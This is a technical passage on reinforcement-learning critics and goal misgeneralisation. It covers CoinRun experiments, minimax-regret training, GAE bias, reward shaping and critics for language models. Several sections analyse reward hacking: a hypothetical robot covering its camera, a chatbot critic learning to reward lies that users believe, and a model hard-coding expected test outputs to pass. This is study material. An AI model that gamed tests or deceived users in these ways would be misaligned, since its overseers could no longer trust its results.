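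$$\hat V - F(0) = \sum_j a_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha a)}{\partial a_j}\, d\alpha$$

The integral measures how strongly the estimate responds to each activation as all the activations rise gradually from zero to their actual levels. The terms add up to the critic's estimate minus a baseline, so every part of the estimate belongs to an activation at a particular place on the screen. Grouping similar activations then gives a map with labels such as coin, enemy or buzzsaw.

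The maps showed the causes of some odd mistakes. The critic's estimate of the chance of success once rose from 95 to 98 per cent for a single step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background looked like a coin. Another time, it fell from 94 to 85 per cent when the crouching character looked like a buzzsaw. Both errors were too brief to affect what the agent did.

Hilton and colleagues tested the labels by editing the network to remove the buzzsaw signal. Deaths by buzzsaw rose from 0.37 to 12.76 per cent of levels, while other failures hardly changed, so the label for that signal was right. But when they made the buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, it died by buzzsaw in 32.20 per cent of levels. The edited network must therefore have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws, which the labels had missed.

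The sign of an attribution is harder to trust. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If the estimate should rise by 2 points there, the critic can add 1 for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Hilton and colleagues suspect that such correlations explain why hazards sometimes received positive attributions. Langosco and colleagues had the same problem and looked only at the size of the attributions.

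Changing the scene and recording how the critic's estimate changes avoids some of these problems. The comparison of 950 images essentially did this, and *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) does it by slightly altering an observed state. After long training, the critic distinguished a diamond that was present from one that the agent could collect, which typically requires a tool such as a pickaxe. A critic can therefore learn a good deal more about its world than where the reward usually lies. But the method only tests changes that somebody thinks to make. An engineer who never separated the coin from the wall would find nothing wrong with the CoinRun critic.

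### Which features a network picks up

Langosco and colleagues expected networks to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or come up more often, and one of their games supports this. An agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and it trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys, half of which were useless, before opening the last chest. Collecting keys had been a good guide to reward while keys were scarce, and it happened earlier and more often than the reward.

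But it is hard to predict which feature will be the easy one. In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the yellow gem 89 per cent of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape generally mattered more than colour in a larger experiment, also with PPO in mazes. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a certain shape and colour, then trained most of them on a second object. Afterwards they tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects.

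The preferences were surprisingly orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and the scores correctly predicted which object was more popular in about 90 per cent of pairs held back from the fitting. Features of the first goal kept some of their value after training on the second. A feature that both goals shared grew stronger and kept the new feature from gaining much value.

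Their model of how this happens has the same structure as the sum for the coin and the wall. Each feature has its own learning speed, and training on one object raises the value of other objects according to the features they share with it. The model used 57 fitted parameters for 298 agents and predicted their preferences well. A version fitted only to agents trained on one goal also worked for agents trained on two. The experiment measured the agents' behavior rather than their critics' estimates, and they trained each agent only once. Still, the results suggest that the direction of these errors is predictable once someone has measured the biases of a particular kind of network.

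Other work from 2026 looks at critics directly, and most of it finds that their design matters a great deal outside the training data:

- *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied critics that learn from recorded data how to value progress towards a given goal. In a large maze, standard networks spread high values too widely, and a different architecture gave much more accurate estimates.
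- *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) compared the usual critic for language models with a generative one, itself a text-generating model. On the training problems the generative critic's squared error was only modestly lower. On harder competition problems it was more than 50 per cent lower.
- *WCM* (2026) looked at robots controlled by models that combine vision, language and action. With one common method, performance on unfamiliar tasks dropped late in training. When the researchers removed the critic by fixing its value at zero, the robots did better on unfamiliar tasks at a similar level of skill on familiar ones, which suggests that the critic had overfitted.

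*Gauging, Measuring, and Controlling Critic Complexity in Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured the complexity of critics during training and added a penalty to control it. The relationship between complexity and performance depended on the task, so designers can't assume that making a critic simpler will help it generalise.

### Training on more varied levels

The obvious remedy is to stop always placing the coin by the wall during training. Langosco and colleagues found that placing it at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the results. The remedy was less effective in a maze with cheese in the top right corner, where the agent kept using location as its guide until the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere within quite a large region around the corner.

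Hilton and colleagues had already found that variety in general strongly affects CoinRun agents. Agents trained on 100 levels completed only 62 to 64 per cent of new ones, against more than 99 per cent for agents trained on 100,000. With 100 levels, the critic's estimate climbed smoothly through each level, as if it had memorised the number of steps left, and it responded to irrelevant objects in the background. Langosco's agents also trained on 100,000 levels, but the varied scenery did not help them because the coin was always in the same place.

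Training may fail to teach an agent the true goal if only a small share of levels separates that goal from the proxy. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) give a simple reason in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Suppose returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a share α of the training levels separates the two goals. An agent that always pursues the proxy then loses at most α on average. Real training stops short of the best possible average return, and if it stops within a distance ε that is at least as large as α, it may stop at that agent. For example, if the coin is away from the wall in 1 per cent of levels, an agent that ignores coins loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.02 of the best average may produce that agent.

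Their alternative is to train on the levels where the agent falls furthest short. The regret of a policy $\pi$ on a level $\theta$ is the best achievable return minus the return that the policy gets:

$$\text{regret}(\pi,\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V_R(\pi',\theta) - V_R(\pi,\theta)$$

An adversary, in practice a second algorithm, picks the levels with the most regret for the agent to train on. An agent that runs past coins has high regret on levels where the coin is away from the wall, so the adversary keeps picking those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if the agent can observe the whole level, a policy within ε of the lowest achievable maximum regret is also within ε of the best return on any mixture of levels from the adversary's set.

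In practice, the adversary has to find the revealing levels and estimate the regret on them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three maze games. With ordinary training on a fixed mixture of levels, agents stopped pursuing the proxy only when the share of revealing levels reached about 10 per cent in two of the games and about 1 per cent in the third. In the game with cheese in the corner, every regret-based method worked when 1 per cent of levels were revealing. The best adversary, which also edited levels and was given the exact highest achievable return, worked in all three games at every share above zero tested, down to one level in 100,000.

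Outside a toy maze, nobody knows the highest achievable return. When the same adversary had to estimate it from the agent's best attempts, it failed in the game with keys and chests and did worse than ordinary training. The agent rarely achieved a high return in the revealing levels, so the adversary underestimated how much return the agent was missing there.

The method also assumes that the reward function is reliable in the rare levels the adversary picks. This would be a bad assumption for the cleaning robot that could cover its camera. The robot that cleans has a regret of 2 under the reward function, so an adversary would look for offices where the camera is easy to cover and train the robot there until it covered the camera. Minimax-regret training corrects errors relative to the reward, including the helpful ones.

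### Asking which goal was meant

Another approach is to identify when the system's data fit more than one goal. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in *CoinRun* with the coin at the end of the level, then let it explore 50 levels without rewards and with the coin elsewhere. Their algorithm compared the new images with the old ones and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person looked at a typical high-scoring image for each and picked the coin, providing one bit of information. The agent then trained on that reward function for another 100,000 steps.

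Over 50,000 new levels, this agent got the coin 71.7 per cent of the time. A cautious version that never asked and pursued the average of the two candidate goals got it 65.4 per cent of the time. The standard agent managed 59.1 per cent, barely more than the 55.5 per cent of a simple program that always moved right and picked up coins by accident. The best agent improved on the standard one but still missed more than a quarter of the coins. The result is hard to build on because the algorithm is proprietary, and two of the five researchers worked at the company Aligned AI. The method also depends on the right goal being among the candidates, which is easy to ensure with a coin and a wall but much harder with a concept like honesty.

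Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, instead of a person to give feedback on an agent. They paused the agent's training in the cheese maze after two thirds of its 75 million steps and showed GPT-4 Turbo 300 of its runs. In 80 per cent of queries, GPT-4 Turbo pointed out that the cheese and its location could not be told apart as goals. The researchers then ran the agent in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, had GPT-4 Turbo compare 1,800 pairs of runs, and trained a reward model on its preferences. The agent finished its training in the original mazes with this reward.

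They repeated this with ten sizes of the region where the cheese could appear during training. The new agent did better than the standard one for seven of the sizes and about equally well for the other three. It gained nothing when the cheese was always in the same place. In those mazes, going to the corner and going to the cheese are the same behaviour, so even a perfect reward model would have had nothing to correct.

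The model was much better at judging paths than at finding them. It solved only 10 per cent of the mazes, and none that needed more than three moves, but it correctly judged whether a given path reached the cheese 77 per cent of the time. Half of those paths did, so guessing would have scored 50 per cent. Language models have improved enormously since then, so the ratio between the two scores is more interesting than the scores themselves.

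All these remedies were scored on the agent's behaviour. An actor and its critic can learn different proxies, so even if the agent now collects the coin, its critic may still not assign high value to coins.

### Is the intended concept the simplest one?

A more hopeful view is that inductive bias could lead the critic to learn the concept its designers intended. Networks tend to learn simple functions first, and the intended concept might be the simplest one that fits the rewards. For example, "do not mislead people" sounds simpler than any elaborate substitute.

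Byrnes's counterexample contrasts a negative reward for lying with a negative reward for getting caught lying. If every lie in training was caught, the two fit the data equally well. Which is simpler depends on how much machinery a network needs for each, even though the second is longer in English.

*What Values May an AI Learn?* (2026), an introductory essay on alignment, describes a hypothetical chatbot with three parts: an actor that proposes text, a model that predicts the user's reply, and a critic that predicts reward from the model's internal states. The reward comes from human ratings. To value honesty, the critic needs a comparison between the text and what the model represents as true. The model probably computes this already, since false statements affect how people respond. But the model also represents the user's beliefs, and it probably compares the text with those as well.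 Using either comparison takes the critic about the same amount of computation, and the comparison with the user's beliefs predicts ratings better.

Suppose the chatbot makes 100 statements and users reward the ones they believe. In 84 cases the user's belief agrees with the facts. Ten statements are false but believed, and six are true but disbelieved. A critic that bases its predictions on honesty gets 84 ratings right, while one that bases them on the user's beliefs gets all 100. Each of the other 16 cases weakens reliance on honesty and strengthens reliance on the user's beliefs. According to the essay, honesty would therefore be displaced or never develop.

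When every lie is caught, the data are neutral, and a small advantage in simplicity could tip the critic towards honesty. Here, however, the reward function rewards successful lies. This creates a reward gap, so the critic moves away from what the designers wanted as it becomes more accurate. Simplicity could at most delay that change.

It also doesn't help much that the critic learns simple concepts first. According to the essay, its earliest concept might be whether the user is about to say "great" or "amazing", which is simpler than honesty or belief. Other attractive goals are even less likely to be learned first. "Do what the human wants" presumably means what the person would want if they knew all the consequences, which is more complicated than predicting whether they will like the text.

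The usual reply appeals to natural abstractions, the idea that very different minds will arrive at many of the same concepts because of how the world is structured. Any intelligent observer of the Earth, for example, would probably end up with something like our concept of a tree. A commenter on the essay answered that this applies mainly to the model, which has to predict a rich stream of observations, while the critic predicts only a single number. The critic can use the model's concepts, but it can learn little from that number about which of them to value. Another commenter countered that a single number can carry a lot of information over a long training run if a capable judge assigns it using detailed criteria.

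The essay's claim is also limited to a critic trained from scratch. Today's language models begin by learning from human writing, which, according to the essay, probably does much to make them mostly nice. The essay presents its analysis of honesty as tentative, since what a real critic learns may be far messier than either comparison suggests. That caution seems right to me for the whole debate, because nobody has yet measured which of the two concepts is easier for a network to learn.

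 Until someone does, the case against the hope rests on reasoning about a toy design, and so does the hope.

In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2 per cent of levels was enough to make the system favour the coin over the proxy, because pursuing the proxy reduced its reward in those levels. This suggests that a test for honesty would need lies that look safe to the system but reduce its reward, such as false answers to questions whose answers the designers secretly know. These traps would lower the critic's estimate for lies that seem safe. But they would also be consistent with a critic that values honesty only where there might be a trap, and a reward function that relies on detection cannot penalise undetected lies.

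## How a critic's error affects what the system does

The cleaning robots in the earlier examples did whatever their critic rated highest, so an error that changed the ranking immediately changed their behaviour. Many real systems use their critics less directly. In one common arrangement, the critic's estimates can be wrong by any amount without changing the average training update.

### The critic as a baseline

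Policy-gradient training adjusts the actor directly. The system acts, and training then makes each action it took more or less likely, depending on the return that followed. The average update is

$$g = \mathbb{E}\,[\,G\,\nabla \log \pi(a|s)\,]$$

Here $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability that the actor chooses action $a$ in state $s$, and $\nabla \log \pi(a|s)$ is the direction in which to move the network's weights to make that action more likely.

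Returns are noisy, so trainers usually subtract a baseline from them, typically the critic's estimate for the state. The difference is an estimate of the action's advantage, meaning how much better it is than what the actor usually does there. As long as the baseline $b(s)$ depends only on the state, its average contribution to the update is zero:

$$\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,b(s)\,\nabla \log \pi(a|s) = b(s)\sum_a \nabla \pi(a|s) = b(s)\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

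The first step works because $\nabla \log \pi$ is $\nabla \pi$ divided by $\pi$. The second works because the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weights are. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) proves a slightly more general version, in which the baseline may also depend on anything that happened before the action.

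Suppose a robot chooses between two aisles with equal probability. The left aisle always returns 10 and the right one 8. A simple actor keeps a score for the left aisle. After each trip, training subtracts the baseline from the return and halves the result. It adds this amount to the score if the robot went left and subtracts it if the robot went right.

| Baseline | Change after going left | Change after going right | Average |
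|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +5 | −4 | +0.5 |
| 9 (correct) | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 100 | −45 | +46 | +0.5 |

With the correct baseline, every trip moves the score the right way. With a baseline of 100, a trip to the better aisle lowers that aisle's score by 45, and it would take about 8,300 trips for the noise in the average to shrink to 0.5, the size of the signal. With no baseline, it would take 81. So the critic's error means the system needs more trips to learn, sometimes impractically many, but it doesn't bias the system toward either aisle.

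The order of the updates matters, though. Schulman and colleagues update the actor before they update the critic on the same data. In the extreme case, a critic that already fit the data perfectly would leave no temporal-difference errors, so the actor would learn nothing.

A baseline can't protect against a faulty reward function either. If the robot that can cover its camera learned in this way, it would get a return of 10 the first time it happened to cover the camera. That return would be well above the critic's low estimate for a covered camera, so training would make covering the camera more likely.

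### Where bootstrapping lets the error in

To reduce the noise further, trainers can replace part of the actual return with the critic's later estimates. The simplest way is to use the temporal-difference error as the advantage. Write $e(s)$ for the critic's error at a state, $\hat V(s) - V_R(s)$, and $A(s,a)$ for the true advantage. The average temporal-difference error after action $a$ is then

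$$A(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,[\,e(s')\,] - e(s)$$

The last term is the same for every action, so it acts as a baseline and drops out. The middle term remains because the next state $s'$ depends on the action. An actor trained this way learns to prefer actions that lead to overrated states.

Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the method that Schulman and colleagues proposed, adds up the temporal-difference errors $\delta$ of later steps with shrinking weights:

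$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The setting λ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1. At 0, only the first temporal-difference error counts. At 1, the critic's later estimates cancel in pairs, which leaves the actual return minus the estimate for the starting state, so the critic is only a baseline. Substituting $e$ into the sum shows how much error gets through in between. Apart from the harmless $-e(s_t)$, it is

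$$(1-\lambda)\,\gamma\,\left[\,e(s_{t+1}) + \gamma\lambda\, e(s_{t+2}) + (\gamma\lambda)^2 e(s_{t+3}) + \dots\right]$$

The warehouse robot from the earlier example can enter a left or a right aisle from the loading bay, and it earns 1 for entering either. The return from there is 3 in the left aisle and 4 in the right. With γ at 0.9, going left is worth 3.7 in total and going right is worth 4.6, so right is better. The critic values the right aisle correctly but estimates the left at 6. With λ at 0, the actor learns from totals of 6.4 for left and 4.6 for right, and comes to prefer the left.

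If the critic is wrong only about the entrance to the left aisle, the error adds 2.7 × (1 − λ) to the estimate for going left, and the actor learns the correct preference whenever λ is above two thirds. At the common setting of 0.95, the error adds only 0.135. But if the left aisle is very long and the critic overrates every point along it by 3, the error adds 0.93 to the estimate for going left even at 0.95, making it higher, at 4.63 against 4.6.

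Schulman and colleagues considered this kind of bias worse than noise because no amount of data removes it. They found that with λ at 0, the bias was too large for the method to be usable. A simulated two-legged robot learned to walk best with λ between 0.96 and 0.99, so relying on the critic a little still helped.

Wei and colleagues worked out when more data stops helping. They measured how closely an update points in the direction that would really increase reward, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For an update based on $B$ attempts, the match is roughly

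$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

where ν measures the noise and $c$ is the ceiling that bias imposes. Suppose a method with a critic has a $c$ of 0.8 and a ν of 100, while one without has a $c$ of 1 and a ν of 1,000. With 100 attempts per update, the critic's method is ahead, by 0.57 to 0.30. They draw level at 1,500, and at 10,000 the method without a critic leads by 0.95 to 0.80. On a simulated running robot, the formula predicted the measured match with a typical error of 0.003, and the updates that relied most heavily on the critic lost more of their accuracy as training went on.

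### Choosing the action with the highest value

Some systems have no separate actor. In Q-learning, for example, the critic estimates a value $\hat Q(s,a)$ for each action in a state, and the system takes the action with the highest estimate. This choice depends on the estimates alone, not on actual returns, so if an error gives the wrong action the highest estimate, the system takes that action every time it reaches that state.

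An error that adds the same amount to the value of every action in a state doesn't affect how the system chooses among them, even if the amount varies from one state to the next. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that this holds for any rule that depends only on the differences between the values. That includes the two most popular rules for exploring, which are to take a random action now and then, or to choose each action with a probability that rises with its value.

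An error that is the same for every option cancels out only when the options are compared within one state. The warehouse robot's critic overrated the whole left aisle by 3. This wouldn't affect the robot's choices inside that aisle, but it did affect the choice at the loading bay, where the robot was comparing one aisle with another.

### Shifts that cancel over time

There is a way of shifting values differently in every state without disturbing any choice. It comes from work on reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to speed up learning. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied a bonus for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ of the form

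$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where Φ, the potential, can be any function of the state. Over a whole run, everything the system gains by entering a state it pays back on leaving, and the return changes only by $-\Phi$ of the starting state. Every action available in that state therefore loses the same amount of value, and the best policy stays the best.

In the example of the stepping stone that led to a goal, the reward for standing on the stone was raised from −1 to 5, and the system stood there forever. If the stone had instead been given a potential of 6 and everything else a potential of 0, then without discounting the system would have gained 6 on arrival, nothing extra for staying, and lost 6 on leaving. So a full circuit would still have scored 99, and standing on the stone would still have scored −1 per step.

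Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the rewards by a positive constant, no other change is guaranteed to preserve the best policies without more knowledge of the environment. They traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to bonuses that lacked this guarantee. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later characterised all the changes to a reward function that preserve the best policies in a given task.

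Wiewiora compared a Q-learner that receives a potential-based bonus with one that doesn't but starts with the potential function Φ added to all its values. Given the same experience, both make the same corrections at every step and choose actions with the same probabilities. A critic whose initial errors depend only on the state is therefore no more dangerous than a potential-based bonus.

If the initial values are too low, a system may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to first reach a goal. If they are too high and the environment has no randomness, the time grows only polynomially, because the system lowers the value of each disappointing action and tries another. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that the initial values also mattered on a 25 × 25 grid, where they determined whether the shaping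 bonus helped the agent recognise good actions, even with the best possible values as the potential.

### The most that a greedy choice can lose

For errors that do change the ranking, there is a worst case. Suppose that no action value is off by more than ε from its correct value, assuming the best possible behaviour afterwards. Errors of that size can only swap actions whose values differ by 2ε or less, so a single choice loses at most 2ε. If the system makes such a mistake at every step, the discounted losses add up to

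$$2\epsilon + \gamma\,2\epsilon + \gamma^2\,2\epsilon + \dots = \frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

Singh and Yee proved an upper bound on this loss for Q-learning in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (1994). With ε at 0.5 and γ at 0.9, the loss can reach 10. It could reach only 9 with a critic that evaluates states, because that system calculates the next reward exactly and uses its critic only for the rewards after it, which multiplies the critic's error by γ.

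A simple example shows the worst case. A robot repeatedly chooses between two buttons. The first gives a reward of 1 and the second gives nothing, and rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step. Pressing the first button for ever is worth 10. Pressing the second once and then switching to the first is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the critic estimates both at 9.5, each estimate is off by only half a point. But if the robot breaks the tie in favour of the second button, it will press that button for ever and earn nothing instead of 10.

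The bound assumes that the critic has stopped learning or that training can't remove its errors. Otherwise, the second button's value would fall each time the robot pressed it without reward, and the robot would soon switch.

Singh and Yee warn that a small loss doesn't always mean the system nearly succeeded. If the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal 50 steps away and γ is 0.9, that reward is worth about 0.005 at the start, so a system that never reaches the goal has almost no loss. They also point out that nobody can calculate ε in practice without knowing the best achievable values. Engineers can instead measure how much one more update would change the estimates. If it would change none of them by more than 0.5, and γ is 0.9, the loss is guaranteed to be no more than 100.

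The same reasoning extends to the designers' intention. If the critic error never exceeds ε and the reward gap never exceeds η (eta), then the critic's estimate is never further than ε + η from the intended value. The loss by the designers' standards is therefore at most

$$\frac{2(\epsilon+\eta)}{1-\gamma}$$

With both errors at 0.5 and γ at 0.9, this comes to 20. The guarantee is valid, but it uses only the sizes of the errors, not their signs, so it is no tighter when they cancel.

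The robot with the camera shows how misleading that can be. It chooses once between whole plans, so errors don't accumulate and the bound on its loss is 2(ε + η). Its largest critic error, ε, is 9 and its largest reward gap, η, is 15, so the bound allows a loss of 48. The actual loss is zero because the robot cleans. Correcting the critic lowers the bound to 30, which an engineer who judged the critic by this bound would see as an improvement, but the robot then covers its camera and loses 13.

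### Planning with imagined outcomes

A planner uses a model of the world to predict where several courses of action lead, then scores the predicted outcomes with a critic. The Go program AlphaGo searched through possible moves with the help of a network that predicted who would win. Kazemnejad and colleagues note that its successor, AlphaZero, also trained its actor on the results of the search. An error in the critic could therefore affect both the move AlphaZero plays and the actor's later choices.

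Of the four uses, I think planning is the most exposed to the critic's errors. A planner compares outcomes in different states, so an error that inflates the value of a whole state no longer cancels out. The critic also scores outcomes that the system has never experienced, and a search over many such outcomes tends to find the ones it overrates. Finally, planning uses the critic whenever the system acts, whereas a critic used only as a baseline or in GAE can be deleted after training.

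Looking further ahead reduces the critic's influence. If a planner predicts the rewards of the next ten steps and uses the critic only for what follows, then with γ at 0.9 only about 35 per cent of the critic's error enters the planner's estimate. But the predicted rewards come from the reward function, so the planner depends more on that function being right. If covering its camera would raise a robot's reward, a robot that can predict the camera's readings will predict that higher reward, however low the critic's estimate.

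### How accurate critics are in practice

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, tested critics on simulated walking robots. On data not used in training, the critics' estimates closely matched the kind of targets they had been trained on, but were off by about 50 per cent from the robots' actual returns. A critic could match its targets and still misjudge the returns because the targets were built partly from its own earlier estimates.

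The researchers then measured how much noise different baselines removed. A far more accurate value function, fitted to 5 million steps of experience, removed a lot. With the amount of data that trainers normally use, the ordinary critic was only slightly better than no baseline. Yet agents trained without a baseline earned almost ten times less reward. A critic that is wrong by half can evidently still be very useful as a baseline.

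Better critics do help. In *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search*, Marchesini and Amato (2023) searched among slightly altered copies of the critic for one that fitted the returns better, and got higher returns on standard simulated robots without collecting more experience.

The language-model critics that Kazemnejad and colleagues tested were near chance at picking the best of five next steps, and they got worse as a solution went on. The researchers suspect that early steps resembled the training data closely enough for the critics to rely on memory, while later steps were more varied. Estimating the value by averaging over sampled continuations became more accurate towards the end, where the critics were least reliable, because the outcome was usually settled by then.

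*Unlocking the Critic* allows a direct comparison because it used the same frozen critic as both the baseline and the reward. The critic gave longer answers lower scores than shorter answers to the same problem, even when both were correct or both were incorrect. With λ at 1, this kind of bias in the baseline only adds noise. But when the researchers used the raw score as the reward, the model shortened its answers by 73 per cent within 100 steps and in effect stopped reasoning.

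They fixed this by correcting the score for length and then rounding it to 0 or 1, so that pushing the score higher brought no extra reward. The model then did about as well as one trained on real marks, averaging 41.1 per cent on four tests against 41.8. But the critic became more lenient. It passed 0.5 to 1 percentage points more answers than the real checker at the start, and about 5 points more after 300 steps.

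### Repairing critics for language models

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and in reasoning tasks it usually receives a reward only after the last one. Yuan, Yue and colleagues explain in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) why PPO often failed on long answers. When they trained a model on competition mathematics with standard PPO, its answers got shorter and it scored only 5.6 per cent on AIME, a difficult American competition.

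They traced the shortening of answers to how the critic was initialized. Practitioners commonly started the critic as a copy of a reward model, which is trained to score only finished answers. It gives unfinished text low scores, and the earlier the cut, the lower the score. The critic's estimate therefore rose with each token as an answer grew, even when the reasoning had not improved. GAE credited each rise to the tokens before it. Early tokens had the most rises after them, so they got the most credit, and the model learned to write less. The reward came from a rule that checked the final answer and did not favor short ones, so the critic's error, not the reward function, caused the harm.

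Before training the model, Yuan and colleagues kept it fixed and trained the critic on the actual returns from its answers. About 100 steps of this worked better than 50 or 150. They also set λ to 1 for the critic and kept it a little lower for the actor. With λ at 0.95, a reward that arrives 1,000 tokens later shrinks by a factor of more than $10^{22}$, so the critic learns nothing about early tokens.

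With both changes and the actor's λ set to 0.99, the model scored 41.9 per cent on AIME, compared with 35.8 for GRPO. With the actor's λ set to 1, it scored only 29.4, so accepting some bias from a good critic to reduce noise improved the score.

Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, combined seven changes to PPO and beat GRPO and another critic-free method, DAPO, on the 2024 AIME problems. One of the changes makes λ depend on the length $H$ of the answer:

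$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha H}$$

With α at 0.5, λ is 0.998 for an answer of 1,000 tokens, and the real return still has a weight of about 14 per cent at the first token. The weight is almost the same for much longer answers. With a fixed λ, the weight would shrink towards zero as answers got longer, and early tokens would depend on the critic alone.

Most of the work since then has been about getting a critic that is good enough from the start:

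- Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, keep the critic's estimates within the range of possible rewards, train it on full returns and show it information hidden from the model, such as the correct answer. With one answer per problem, their method matched or beat one that samples a group of answers.
- *S3AC* (2026) trained a critic in advance on attempts by models of different strengths. It was more accurate early on than a critic trained only on the starting model's attempts, and the final performance was higher.
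- *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) blames instability mainly on the way the model and the critic depend on each other while both are changing. Its remedies include updating them at different rates and freezing part of the critic.

General intelligence is no substitute for this training. *Bringing Value Models Back* found that GPT-5 estimated values poorly when it didn't know enough about the model it was judging. That makes sense, because even a strong mathematician who sees that a proof is nearly complete may not know whether a weak student will finish it.

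Some problems blamed on the critic may also have had other causes. *Unlocking the Critic* compares 74 of its own training runs. Of the 29 that made several updates on each batch of answers, 23 became unstable, compared with 8 of the 45 that made only one. The runs also differed in other ways, so the comparison only suggests that the repeated updates caused the instability.

### Training without a critic

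GRPO avoids a critic's errors by using the average reward of a group of answers to the same problem as the baseline. If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25. The correct answers get an advantage of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25, though many versions then rescale these figures. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so GRPO penalizes a good step in a wrong answer as much as the mistake that made it wrong. If all eight answers get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that problem.

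Training without a critic works better than the older theory would suggest. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) argues that such training still uses values implicitly, because the ordinary update computation carries credit from later tokens back to earlier ones through the model's attention mechanism, roughly as a value function would.

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, calls critic-free training "the practical default" and says it is popular because language models can easily produce several answers and a full-sized critic needs a lot of memory. According to Kazemnejad and colleagues, such a critic takes 112 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues write that open-source developers largely gave up critics after the success of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with GRPO, and that interest in critics has only recently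 revived.

The revival is strongest for agents that take many steps, where each attempt takes a lot of computation and sampling a group of them is wasteful. *Li²SAO* (2026) found that GRPO did better on single-turn reasoning, while a method with a critic did better on tasks with many turns. The critic method started slowly because its critic was still untrained, so the researchers used group averages at first and switched to the critic later. Models can also learn from single attempts without a critic. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the average reward of the whole batch as the baseline and kept training stable for 6,000 updates on a small model and 1,450 on a larger one.

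Dropping the critic removes its error but leaves the reward gap unchanged. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a programming task, and the reward is 1 if the tests pass. Seven honest attempts fail. In the eighth, the model recognises the tests and prints the expected outputs, so it passes. The average reward is 0.125, so the cheat gets an advantage of 0.875 and each honest attempt gets −0.125. A perfect critic would estimate the chance of success at 0.125 before the first token, and with λ at 1 the opening token of each attempt would get the same advantages. A bad critic used as this baseline would only add noise. A critic that fails to predict the reward for cheating could keep that reward from reinforcing the decision to cheat only if its estimates replaced the returns that follow the decision, as they do when λ is low.

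## Why maximising a critic's estimate finds its overestimates

Suppose a robot is in a room with ten levers that do nothing, so each is worth 0. The robot's critic has learned from noisy experience, and its ten estimates scatter around 0 like independent draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The estimate for each lever is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages 1.54. The highest estimate is too low only if all ten are, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024.

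Researchers call this effect maximisation bias, and it grows with the number of options. The highest estimate averages 0.56 with 2 levers, 2.51 with 100 and 3.24 with 1,000. It rises because the system has more errors to choose from and takes the highest, even though the critic is just as accurate about each lever.

The errors don't have to be random or independent. As van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) proved in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, if $m$ equally good actions have errors that sum to exactly zero, and the average squared error is $C$, then the highest estimate is too high by at least

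$$\sqrt{\frac{C}{m-1}}$$

With ten levers and $C = 1$, the smallest possible bias is 0.33. It is that small only when the critic overestimates nine levers by 0.33 and underestimates the tenth by 3.

The bias also depends on how close the options are in value. Thrun and Schwartz (1993) gave the earliest analysis in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, assuming errors uniformly distributed between −ε and ε. For $n$ equally good actions, the highest estimate is then too high by ε(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average, or about 0.82 for ten levers with ε = 1. If one action is so much better than the rest that it always has the highest estimate, the bias disappears. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected little bias in board games, where few moves are good, and a lot in navigation, where many small movements are about equally useful.

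### How the overestimate reaches earlier states

Suppose the corridor outside the lever room has a second door, and going through it earns a reward of 1. Bootstrapping assigns the lever door the highest lever estimate, discounted by γ. With γ = 0.9, that averages 0.9 × 1.54 = 1.39, so on average the useless room looks better than the certain reward.

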